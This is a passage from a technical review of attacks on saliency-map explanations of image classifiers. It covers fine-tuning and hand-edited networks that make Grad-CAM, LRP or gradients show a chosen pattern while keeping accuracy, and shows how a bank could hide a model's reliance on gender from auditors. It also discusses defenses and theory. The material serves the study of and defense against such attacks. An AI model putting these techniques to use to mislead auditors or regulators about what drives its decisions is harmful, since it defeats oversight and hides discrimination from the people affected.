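Over all 24 fooled networks, including the Active ones, top-1 accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 3.1 points, for Location fooling of LRP$_T$ on ResNet50, and the smallest was 0.2 points. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring, fell by about 0.8 points on average.

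These losses are small, but a fall of 1.9 points on 50,000 images means about 950 fewer correct predictions, far more than chance would produce. Anyone who knows ResNet50's published accuracy could notice the drop, but a regulator who receives a company's own model has no such figure to compare it with.

An attacker who can also change the network's architecture can fool the explanation without losing any accuracy. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) edited a trained VGG-16 by hand instead of training it further. They added a 513th feature map to the 512 that Grad-CAM combines in this network. The new map always contained the same drawing of a smiley face, with much larger values than the other maps. They connected it to the next layer through large weights, which also gave it a large weight in Grad-CAM. Because the drawing never changes, it adds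 the same constant to the next layer for every image, and they cancelled this constant by subtracting it from the biases.

Grad-CAM showed the smiley for every input to the edited network. In theory, the edit does not change the network's scores. Measured accuracy was 71.592% before the edit and 71.594% after, a difference of one image, which Viering and colleagues attribute to rounding errors.

A user would soon notice that every explanation is the same, so Viering and colleagues also built a version in which a small random network produces the extra feature map, making the explanation vary from image to image. The extra feature map's effect on the scores then varies too, so they passed it through a sawtooth function, which rises steeply and drops back to zero before exceeding 0.01. Grad-CAM depends on the slope, which is large, while the scores can change by at most 0.01. Accuracy matched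 the original network's to five decimal places.

Both versions contain extra parts that anyone who inspects the architecture could find. The attack by Heo and colleagues leaves the architecture unchanged, but in exchange it loses a point or two of accuracy. A smaller loss may be possible, because they report only one setting of $\lambda$ per combination and don't show how success and accuracy trade off as $\lambda$ varies.

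### Swapping the maps of two classes

Active fooling was much less reliable. The table gives success rates in per cent on the 200 held-out composite pictures, first for the elephant map and then for the fire engine map.

| Map used in training | Map tested | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP$_T$ | LRP$_T$ | 94.5; 95.0 | 34.0; 31.5 | 0.0; 0.0 |
| LRP$_T$ | Grad-CAM | 96.5; 96.5 | 90.5; 75.0 | 0.0; 0.0 |
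| Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | 1.0; 70.0 | 76.0; 87.5 | 4.0; 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | LRP$_T$ | 0.0; 1.0 | 0.0; 0.0 | 0.0; 0.0 |

On VGG19, training on LRP$_T$ swapped nearly all the maps, including the Grad-CAM maps. Training on Grad-CAM directly moved the fire engine map onto the elephants in 70% of the pictures but moved the elephant map in only 1%. On DenseNet121 the best result was 4%, or eight pictures.

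Heo and colleagues suggest that the threshold may be too strict for DenseNet121, because some of its maps look partly fooled. A map spread evenly over both objects would fall short of the 0.5 needed to pass, even though it is less informative than the original.

They also suggest a link between success and the complexity of the network. If complexity means the number of weights, the direction of the link is unexpected, since VGG19 has about 144 million weights and DenseNet121 about 8 million. The two also differ in depth and in how their layers connect, so three networks are too few to identify the cause.

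The swap did not seem to ruin the predictions for the two classes. Heo and colleagues checked top-5 accuracy on the 50 validation photographs of each class, and most figures stayed within a few images of the original. The largest change was in the VGG19 trained on LRP$_T$, the network on which the swap worked best, where correct answers for fire engines fell from 47 to 39 out of 50. That fall could still be due to chance, since they made twelve such comparisons.

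The reviewer's objection to the composite pictures and the single pair of classes was reasonable, and these results do not resolve it. Each object in a 2 by 2 grid has its own quadrant and never overlaps the other, whereas objects in a street scene would differ in size and might touch. The training pictures also all came from one pair of classes, so the success rates may not hold for classes that look more alike than an elephant and a fire engine. The three authors responded by promising a more thorough study of Active fooling in future work, but the published paper still has only one pair. The same reviewer concluded that the experiments clearly establish that the attack by Heo and colleagues is possible, but remained unsure how easy it is and how well it generalises.

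The conference reached a similar overall assessment. It called Heo and colleagues' examples far from sufficient and asked for real cases of discrimination, noting that parole and credit decisions do not use image networks of this kind. It still recommended accepting the paper as a "teaser" whose case was still unproved.

The income classifier was meant as a realistic case. Its accuracy was 76.8% both before and after fooling. This is weak evidence that fooling does little harm to accuracy on such data, because about 76% of the people in this census data set earn \$50,000 or less. A model that always predicted the lower income would do almost as well, so the classifier had little accuracy to lose.

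### Transfer between explanation methods

An attack transfers if training it against one explanation method also fools another. This matters to an auditor who runs a second method as a check. The next table gives success rates, in per cent, on the method the attack was not trained against.

| Penalty | Trained on | Tested on | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP$_T$ | Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 42.1 | 35.7 |
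| Location | Grad-CAM | LRP$_T$ | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Top-k | LRP$_T$ | Grad-CAM | 31.5 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | LRP$_T$ | 30.9 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Center-mass | LRP$_T$ | Grad-CAM | 49.9 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | LRP$_T$ | 66.3 | 0.8 | 21.8 |

Training on LRP$_T$ fooled Grad-CAM in 45% of cases on average, while training on Grad-CAM fooled LRP$_T$ in only 15%. The whole difference comes from ResNet50 and DenseNet121. On VGG19, transfer was about equally strong in both directions for Top-k fooling and somewhat stronger from Grad-CAM to LRP$_T$ for the other two penalties. Active fooling on VGG19, by contrast, transferred nearly completely from LRP$_T$ to Grad-CAM and hardly at all the other way.

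Heo and colleagues attribute transfer partly to the fact that all these methods use gradients in some form, but they don't explain the asymmetry. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM reduces the gradient over each feature map to a single average. Training can change these averages without much effect on the detailed pattern of contributions that LRP traces from neuron to neuron. Fooling LRP requires changing that pattern, which will often change the averages too. This would not explain why VGG19 behaves differently.

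Heo and colleagues used the plain gradient maps at the late layer only for testing. These maps show the same asymmetry more sharply on VGG19 and ResNet50. Location fooling of LRP$_T$ also fooled the gradient maps on 66.8% of images for VGG19 and 81.1% for ResNet50, while location fooling of Grad-CAM fooled them on 0.0% for both networks. On DenseNet121, however, the rates were 88.2% for LRP$_T$ fooling and 92.1% for Grad-CAM fooling.

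### Problems with the success rate

Part of the evidence depends on thresholds that Heo and colleagues set by looking at pictures. They show no results for other thresholds, so it is unclear whether the failed attempts behind the 26.6% success rate for LRP$_T$ on DenseNet121 barely changed the maps or narrowly missed the 0.2 threshold. An average loss, or a curve of success rate against threshold, would show which.

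They also give no success rates for unmodified networks. This omission is harmless for Center-mass and Active fooling, because both measures compare the new map with the original, so an unmodified network would always fail. But the Location measure uses only the new map, so a network whose ordinary maps already emphasised the edges would pass without an attack.

The transfer results partly fill this gap. After training on LRP$_T$, only 0.8% of VGG19's Grad-CAM maps passed the Location test, and after training on Grad-CAM, at most 5.8% of the LRP$_T$ maps passed on any network, so probably few of these maps passed before the attack. It is less clear how many of DenseNet121's gradient maps did. They passed about 90% of the time after two different attacks that did not train on them, and in both cases more often than the maps that the attack did train on. Either the attacks transferred unusually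 well, or many of these maps already highlighted the frame before the attack.

A better control would be a network that receives the same extra training with $\lambda = 0$. Ordinary training also changes saliency maps a little, and on a 7 by 7 map a shift of one cell is enough to pass the Center-mass test. ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps passed this test on 67.3% of images when the attack targeted Grad-CAM and on 66.4% when it targeted LRP$_T$. This could mean that the LRP$_T$ attack transferred almost completely to Grad-CAM, or that extra training of any kind moves the maps about this much.

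The NeurIPS reviewer objected that the success rate comes from the loss that the attack minimises, and asked for a direct comparison of the maps before and after the attack, such as a rank correlation. The authors replied that a low correlation would not show whether Location fooling had worked. They are right, since a scrambled map would have a low correlation with the original without resembling the frame. But the success rate does not show how much a map changed. Viering and colleagues avoided thresholds by reporting the average distance between each map and the target. With maps scaled to a maximum of 1, this distance was 0.011 for the smiley.

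Measures of this kind can't show whether the network still relies on the object it classifies. Heo and colleagues tested this separately by removing pixels, and found that one of the fooled networks still depended on mostly the same regions as the original.

Another reviewer asked whether further training on the original task would undo the fooling. Heo and colleagues instead added random noise to the weights of a fooled ResNet50. Its accuracy declined in much the same way as the original network's, and the fooling success rate did not change radically. This test did not answer the reviewer's question, because further training, unlike random noise, moves the weights in a particular direction, towards lower classification loss.

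### A corner mask on three smaller data sets

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) repeated the attack with input gradients in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*. They trained ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, with an extra loss term that pulled the input gradients towards a mask in the top left corner of the image. They report the same classification accuracy as with cross-entropy alone.

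Two of their three data sets have a known correct answer for the saliency map. The first is a version of MNIST in which a large digit sits somewhere on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise, and the correct map marks the large digit. The second is a set of chest X-rays in which they added a barely visible patch of noise to every image labelled "normal". When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. This confirmed that the network relied only on the patch, so the correct map marks the patch.

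Success was measured by how much of the correct region each explanation method still found. If that region has $n$ pixels, it is compared with the $n$ highest-scoring pixels in the explanation map. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

| Explanation method | Digits, original | Digits, fooled | X-rays, original | X-rays, fooled |
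|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |

The explanation method FullGrad combines the input gradient with the contributions of the biases in every layer. On the digits, the attack removed all of the overlap for input gradients and most of it for Grad-CAM, so it transferred to a method it had not trained on. SmoothGrad, which Heo and colleagues had found much harder to fool, lost about a third of its overlap. The X-ray results are informative only for FullGrad and DiET, because the other three methods barely found the patch before the attack.

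Bhalla and colleagues propose an alternative called Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET). It starts with a copy of the network and a mask for each image that keeps every pixel, then alternates between two steps. The first step shrinks the masks as far as possible while keeping the copy's output nearly the same when a uniform colour replaces the pixels outside the mask. The second trains the copy to tolerate this replacement and still match the original network's predictions. The final masks are the explanation.

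DiET still worked well on the fooled digit network but lost about a quarter of its overlap on the X-rays. However, it explains a retrained copy rather than the fooled network. The copies gave the same predictions as the fooled networks on 99% of the digit images, all the X-rays and 97% of the images in the third data set, photographs of faces sorted by hair colour. The copies may still make those predictions for different reasons, since the fooling attack relies on two networks that agree in their predictions but differ in their maps. The evidence for DiET is stronger on the first two data sets, where the answers are known, than on ordinary photographs. DiET also requires access to the network's weights and suitable images for the extra training.

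### Replications with a border mask

Piland and colleagues tested the border mask on four ImageNet classifiers, two of which Heo and colleagues had also used. They trained each network for one more pass through the data and compared its Grad-CAM maps for 5,000 validation images before and after. With min-max scaling, the mean squared error was 0.10 for DenseNet-121, 0.23 for ResNet-50, 0.25 for Inception-v3 and 0.11 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Two maps of independent random values between 0 and 1 would have a mean squared error of about 0.17. ResNet and DenseNet rank in the same order as in Heo and colleagues' 2019 results, but these errors do not measure how many maps came close to the mask.

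The same training also affected related explanation methods, by amounts that depended on both the method and the network. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient rather than by an average gradient, changed about as much as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++, which uses higher-order derivatives to weight each position separately, changed by only 0.03 to 0.06 on the first three networks, but by 0.15 on ConvNeXt, more than Grad-CAM did.

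The accuracy results come from DenseNet networks that sort iris images into seven classes, such as real eyes, printouts and textured contact lenses. Networks trained with the false border mask reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for networks trained with maps of the regions that people consider important. The comparison did not include networks trained on labels alone, so it cannot show whether either kind of map lowers accuracy.

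In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) applied border fooling to three two-class tasks: normal or abnormal chest X-rays, real or fake irises, and real or synthetic faces. They trained one DenseNet-121 for each task, giving equal weight to cross-entropy and to the match between the class activation map and the border. Class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, weight the last layer's feature maps by the classifier's weights.

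The results were judged by eye from example images, and no success rates were reported. The maps for the X-ray and face networks highlighted the edges of the picture or regions near them, such as the chin and hair, and in most examples missed the subject. The attack partly failed on the iris network, whose map for a fake iris was only slightly distorted. This is weak evidence that networks trained on iris images are harder to fool, because it comes from one network and a few pictures, and the Grad-CAM maps of the seven-class iris networks did come to match the border mask.

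## Why can two models with the same predictions have different saliency maps?

A saliency map depends on how a network's scores would change if the image changed slightly, while accuracy depends only on the network's predictions for the test images. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with two decision boundaries that separate the same data about equally well but run at different angles, so their gradients point in different directions.

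An attacker who can modify a model can change its saliency maps without changing its predictions in two ways. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the attacker can alter the scores without affecting any probability. Realistic images also fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and test accuracy doesn't measure how the network behaves elsewhere.

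### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, analysed the softmax case exactly. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the score of every class:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = P_c(x), \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde S_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

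Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the common factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. This holds for any input, including noise, even if $g$ takes a different value for each image. But the gradient of every score shifts by the gradient of $g$.

An attacker can make the map show a target mask $m$ by choosing $g(x) = K\,m^\top x$, which is $K$ times the sum of the pixel values inside the mask. Its gradient is $Km$ for every image. Suppose an image has four pixels, the original gradient is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0)$ and the mask is $(0,0,0,1)$. The table shows the gradient scaled to sum to one and its mean squared error from the mask.

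| $K$ | New gradient | Normalised map | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.365 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 1) | (0.3, 0.15, 0.05, 0.5) | 0.091 |
| 9 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 9) | (0.06, 0.03, 0.01, 0.9) | 0.0037 |
| 99 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 99) | (0.006, 0.003, 0.001, 0.99) | 0.00004 |

The original slopes are still there, but normalisation makes them invisible. If the fourth pixel is 0.5, $K = 99$ adds 49.5 to each score. Two scores of 3 and 1 become 52.5 and 50.5, but the probabilities remain 0.88 and 0.12.

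Averaging gradients doesn't remove the effect of this choice of $g$, because its gradient is the same everywhere. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, so $g$ still contributes $Km$ to the map. In Integrated Gradients, $g$ adds $K(x_i - x'_i)m_i$ at pixel $i$, which changes the attribution of every masked pixel except those that equal the baseline. Both results assume that the user computes the maps from scores rather than probabilities.

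### The same shift in class activation maps

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) applies the idea to class activation maps. It adds a number $\delta$ to the weight that connects one feature map, $A^i$, to each class. Every class score changes by the same amount, $\delta$ times the average of $A^i$, so the probabilities stay the same. The heatmap, however, gains $\delta A^i$, so a positive $\delta$ brightens it wherever the feature map is active. A large negative $\delta$ pushes those places below zero, and a final ReLU removes them from the heatmap. This edit can only add patterns that the feature maps already contain. Viering and colleagues introduced a new pattern by adding a feature map with a smiley.

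In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19 to add the same amount to every class score, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The amount was 10 times the sum of the activations, across all channels, in the top left cell of the last pooling layer. In their example pictures, Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores moved to the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

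The bright corner is surprising because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards the position of the boosted cell. The edit should therefore raise all the weights by the same amount and brighten the places with the most total activation. The maps probably came from an implementation that keeps the gradient at each position. The main point still holds, because the edit changes the scores' gradients without changing the probabilities.

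Further training on the labels would not remove such a shift. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to score $k$ is $P_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A shared shift $t$ moves all the scores together, so its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L_C}{\partial t} = \sum_k (P_k - y_k) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

A penalty on large weights could still shrink the shift if the multiplier is trainable, but the classification loss does not penalize the shift. Lerma and Lucas add that a shared shift could therefore also arise by accident.

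### What fixes the shared part in ordinary networks

If the classification loss doesn't constrain $g$, it is puzzling that the gradient maps of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation that treats each score as the logarithm of a density, so that $e^{S_c(x)}$ is proportional to the model's joint density of image $x$ and class $c$. Adding $g$ then multiplies the density of $x$ by $e^{g(x)}$ for every class, which changes how likely each image is under the model but not the class it predicts. Gradient maps would look sensible when the implied density resembles the real distribution of images.

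They tested this with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared an ordinary network with two versions that had an extra loss term. In the first, the term pulled the implied density towards the real data, and in the second, it pushed the density away. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient map ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy remained. The first version's maps were better at finding unimportant pixels than the ordinary network's, and the second version's were worse. The ranking was the same when they used all the maps to explain the ordinary network, so it does not only reflect how well each network tolerates altered images.

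The extra terms reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% and 74.9%. A simple penalty on large gradients gave similarly good maps with 76.6% accuracy. The experiment supports a link between density and map quality, but Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why ordinary training produces a realistic density.

### Gradients of probabilities and of score differences

A map computed from probabilities is immune to the shared shift. Lerma and Lucas, in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show this with the chain rule, which gives

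$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

Adding $g$ to every score adds $\partial g/\partial x$ to the first term in the brackets and $\sum_k P_k\,\partial g/\partial x$ to the second. These amounts are equal because the probabilities sum to one, so they cancel. The gradient of a difference such as $S_1 - S_2$ is also unchanged, because subtracting the scores removes $g$. In the four-pixel example, $K = 99$ adds 99 to the fourth slope of both scores, so the fourth slope of their difference stays the same.

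The gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. With two classes, the formula becomes $P_1P_2$ times the gradient of $S_1 - S_2$, and the factor $P_1P_2$ is about 0.0001 when the network is 99.99% sure. Normalisation removes this factor, but only while the numbers are large enough for the computer to represent accurately. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows a picture of an axolotl that a score-based map highlights correctly and a probability-based map misses for this reason. The paper instead explains the sum $S_c + \log P_c$, whose gradient doesn't vanish. However, the raw score in this sum brings $g$ back, so the map is no longer immune to it. Explaining a score difference avoids both the vanishing factor and the dependence on $g$.

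Piland and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a trained attack relies on the shared part. They computed Grad-CAM from the score of a class minus the average of all the other scores. On ordinary ImageNet networks, this gave almost the same maps as standard Grad-CAM, with a mean squared error below 0.001. After training with the border mask, the two kinds of map changed by different amounts:

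| Network | Change in Grad-CAM | Change in the difference map |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On the first three networks, much of the change seems to lie in the part of the gradient that all classes share, but on ConvNeXt it does not. The attack was trained only against ordinary saliency maps, so these numbers don't measure how the difference map would fare if an attacker included it in the loss.

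Srinivas and Fleuret also give a reason such an attack could work. A function such as $\epsilon\sin(\omega x)$ never exceeds $\epsilon$, but its slope reaches $\epsilon\omega$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\omega = 10{,}000$, it changes the output by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10. Adding it to the loss, or to a single class's score, leaves the predictions almost unchanged but alters the gradients, including those of probabilities and score differences. The sawtooth that Viering and colleagues used works the same way. Unlike the linear shift, this change would largely average out in SmoothGrad, because the slope changes sign many times within the range of the noise.

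### A loan model with a redundant input

Anders and colleagues found another way the saliency maps can differ, even if the scores must stay the same. Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans by logistic regression, which computes a linear score and converts it into a probability. The inputs are gender, coded as 1 for men and $-1$ for women, and income, scaled so that the highest is 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the model discriminates heavily against women, and its gradient reveals this.

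The bank now adds a third input, taxes paid, and everyone pays exactly 40% of their income. The original model ignores the new input and has weights $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$. Every applicant satisfies $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$, so the bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing a decision. Anders and colleagues multiply it by 1,000:

$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000 \times (0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$$

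For example, a woman with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in taxes has an original score of $-0.9 + 0.05 = -0.85$ and a new score of $-0.9 + 200.05 - 200 = -0.85$. Both models give her a 30% probability of getting the loan, compared with 72% for a man with the same income. But gender's share of the normalised gradient falls from 90% in the original model to 0.06% in the new one. Anders and colleagues used synthetic applicants because the licences of their two real credit data sets did not allow them to publish the results.

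The bank has limited control over the new explanation. The added weights are always in the ratio 0.4 to $-1$, so taxes must appear about two and a half times as important as income. The trick also depends on the tax rule holding exactly. If the same woman pays 0.195 instead of 0.2, her score rises by $1000 \times 0.005 = 5$ and her probability rises to 98%. A multiplier of 10 would make the model far less sensitive to such deviations, but gender would still account for 6% of the gradient.

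### The theorem for curved data

The pixels in an image are also strongly related, though not by an exact rule like the tax rate. An image of a handwritten digit on a 28 by 28 grid has 784 pixel values, but most of the variation between such images comes from a few properties such as slant and thickness. Anders and colleagues assume that realistic inputs lie on a data manifold, a surface whose dimension $d$ is much smaller than the number of input values $D$. At each image, $d$ directions run along the surface and the other $D - d$ lead off it.

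The network's outputs on the manifold determine its slopes along the manifold, because moving along it leads from one realistic image to another. They do not determine the slopes in the other directions. For any classifier $f$ with bounded slopes and any target map $h^t$, the theorem states that there is another classifier $\tilde f$ such that, for every $x$ on the manifold,

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{MSE}\big(\nabla \tilde f(x),\, h^t(x)\big) \le \frac{d}{D}$$

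The proof has three steps.

1. Near each point of the manifold, choose coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_d$ that run along it and coordinates $v_{d+1}, \dots, v_D$ that lead off it and are zero on it. In this neighbourhood, define $F(u,v) = f(u) + \sum_j h^t_j(u)\,v_j$. On the manifold every $v_j$ is zero, so $F$ equals $f$ and has the same slopes along the surface. Its slope in the direction $v_j$ is $h^t_j$, as the attacker wants.
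2. Join these local functions with smooth weights that add up to one at every point. All the local functions agree on the manifold, so changing from one to the next adds nothing to the slope there.
3. Rescale the original gradient and the target so that all their entries lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Along the manifold, each of the $d$ entries is wrong by at most 1. The other $D-d$ entries match exactly, so the average squared error is at most $d/D$.

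Anders and colleagues prove the same bound for gradient times input and for the version of LRP that is equivalent to it in ReLU networks. For both, they divide the desired score at each position by the input value there, so they need nonzero inputs and shift the data if necessary. The theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, whose path from the baseline usually leaves the manifold, or Grad-CAM, which differentiates with respect to a late layer. A similar argument may hold for Grad-CAM, since the activations of realistic images in that layer could also form a thin surface.

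### Training networks to show the number 42

Nobody can write down the manifold of real images, so Anders and colleagues searched for $\tilde f$ by training. They used the loss that penalises differences between the new scores and the old ones, and between every map and a picture of the number 42. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes).

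The fooled maps resembled the target closely on test images, with an SSIM of about 0.8. In their example pictures, a single manipulated network showed the 42 for input gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They describe the change in accuracy as about 0.2%, but the full results, in per cent, show that it depends on the data set:

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
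| Original | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Fooled on gradients | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Fooled on gradient times input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Fooled on Integrated Gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| Fooled on LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

The loss is at most 0.24 percentage points on the first two data sets and between 0.4 and 0.9 points on CIFAR10. The mean squared change in the probabilities was also larger on CIFAR10, at 0.006 to 0.009, than on MNIST, where it was about 0.001. The networks therefore only approximate the exact agreement in the theorem, and they do so less closely for photographs than for digits.

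These results can't come from adding a large function to every score, as in the softmax construction, because the loss penalises any change in the scores of the training images. Heo and colleagues use cross-entropy, which permits such a shift, so their attack can both shift the scores and change the gradient off the manifold. Anders and colleagues also estimated the manifold and removed the part of each map that pointed off it. The maps of the original and fooled networks then looked similar again, which suggests that most of the manipulation happened off the manifold, as the theory predicts.

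### Existence is not the same as finding the network

The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that a particular architecture can compute it or that gradient descent can find the weights. It applies to whatever network the attacker starts with, so it can't explain why Heo and colleagues swapped nearly all the elephant and fire engine maps on VGG19 and almost none on DenseNet121. It also doesn't explain why their networks lost one or two points of accuracy, because the classifier in the theorem gives the same outputs as the original everywhere on the manifold.

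Ordinary training leaves gradients loosely determined, which makes a successful search more plausible. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved that two binary classifiers can assign the same label to every possible input and have unrelated gradients everywhere except close to the decision boundary. They take any bounded function, add a constant to make it positive wherever the original classifier predicts the positive class, and subtract a constant to make it negative wherever the classifier predicts the negative class. Shifting the function by a constant within each region doesn't change its gradients there. The construction preserves labels but not confidence, so it is weaker than the softmax construction.

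Black and colleagues also found large differences in networks that nobody had manipulated. They trained models on German credit data, varying only the random starting point or leaving out a single training example. Models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features, so a changed saliency map does not prove an attack.

### How thin is the data manifold?

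The bound $d/D$ is useful only if $d$ is small, and nobody knows $d$ for natural photographs. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues chose 30 dimensions because these were enough to reconstruct the images well, which gives a bound of $30/784$, or about 0.038. But Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) note in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that some of the best image generators of the time used nearly as many internal dimensions as there are pixel values. The evidence from MNIST and FashionMNIST may therefore not carry over to ImageNet. This doesn't prove that the manifold of natural photographs has many dimensions, since a generator may use more than it needs.

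Bordt and colleagues generated 1,024-pixel images of digits from a model with exactly 10 internal dimensions, so they knew which directions ran along the manifold. They trained a classifier and measured what fraction of its gradient's length lay along the manifold. The average was 0.31, compared with about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$ for a random direction. Squared lengths add up across perpendicular directions, and $0.31^2$ is about 0.1, so even without an attack, about nine tenths of the gradient's squared length lay in directions off the manifold, where the labels don't directly constrain it.

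Improving a network's accuracy does not necessarily bring its gradients closer to the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues constructed a data set on which the network that separates the classes by the widest margin makes no errors, yet almost half of its gradients are perpendicular to the manifold. In their digit experiment, the fraction of the gradient lying along the manifold rose quickly at the start of training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

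### What a small average error can hide

An error of at most 0.038 doesn't by itself show that the target becomes visible, because a blank map can do as well. If a mask has the value 0.5 on 15% of the pixels and 0 elsewhere, the blank map's error is $0.15 \times 0.5^2$, or 0.0375. The proof also shows that the model's saliency map matches the target exactly in every direction that leads off the manifold.

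The remaining errors can still matter if the target points along the manifold. Suppose every image is a uniform grey with 100 pixels, so brightness is the only direction along the manifold, and the score doesn't depend on brightness. Then the slopes of all the pixels must add up to zero in any network that agrees on the data. An attacker can't produce a map with the same positive value everywhere, because that map points in the brightness direction. The closest possible gradient is zero everywhere. The theorem still holds because step 3 limits the target's total extent in that direction to 0.5. Each pixel's target value is therefore at most 0.05, and the error of the all-zero map is at most $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, which is below the bound of $1/100$.

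Most masks are better choices, because a mask unrelated to the data has on average only $d/D$ of its squared length along the manifold, by the same calculation that Bordt and colleagues use for random directions. The attacker can also multiply the rest of the mask by a large number, so that the original gradient fades after normalisation. In the loan model, the factor of 1,000 is enough by itself to hide gender, even though the bound with two dimensions out of three would be $2/3$, which is almost no constraint.

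A large multiplier makes the network sensitive to small departures from the manifold, as in the example of the woman who paid slightly less tax. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves more generally that gradients lie along the manifold exactly when the model is robust to changes that lead off it. Requiring stable predictions on slightly unrealistic inputs would therefore restrict the freedom that Anders and colleagues exploit, but not the shared shift, which leaves the probabilities unchanged on every input. An attacker who changes only the input has neither freedom, because the network is fixed. Such an attacker relies instead on curvature, which is how fast the gradient turns between neighbouring images with the same output.

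## Can a small change to the input produce the chosen map?

A small change to the input can produce the chosen map if the attacker knows the network's weights. Dombrowski and colleagues slightly altered photographs to give them the saliency maps of unrelated photographs, while the network's outputs stayed almost the same.

### Gradient descent on the image

The attacker starts with an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, then looks for an altered image $x'$ that makes this loss small:

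$$L(x') = \left\|h(x') - h^t\right\|^2 + \gamma\left\|f(x') - f(x)\right\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the new map and the target. The second is the squared change in the network's outputs, for all classes and not just the winning one, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. One step of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the outputs and the saliency map of the current $x'$.
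2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move the pixel values a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range.

Dombrowski and colleagues took 1,500 such steps for most explanation methods. The loss has no term for the size of the change to the image, so it doesn't guarantee a small change. The change tends to stay small because the search starts at the original image and takes short steps.

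The first term needs a huge multiplier because the maps are normalised. If the entries of a 224 by 224 map sum to one, their average is 1/50,176, or about 0.00002, so even two quite different maps have a mean squared error of around $10^{-10}$. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied this error by $10^{11}$.

### Why ReLUs block the search

For gradient maps, step 2 needs the second derivative of the score with respect to the image, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

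A ReLU network can compute $\max(a,b)$ for positive inputs as $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. The output is 1 at both $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$, but the gradient is $(1,0)$ at the first point, where only $a$ matters, and $(0,1)$ at the second, where only $b$ matters. The two points are $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.014$ apart, so a tiny change to the input reverses the map without changing the output. Sarpong and Commey explain that, in general, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, while its gradient is piecewise constant and jumps from one piece to the next.

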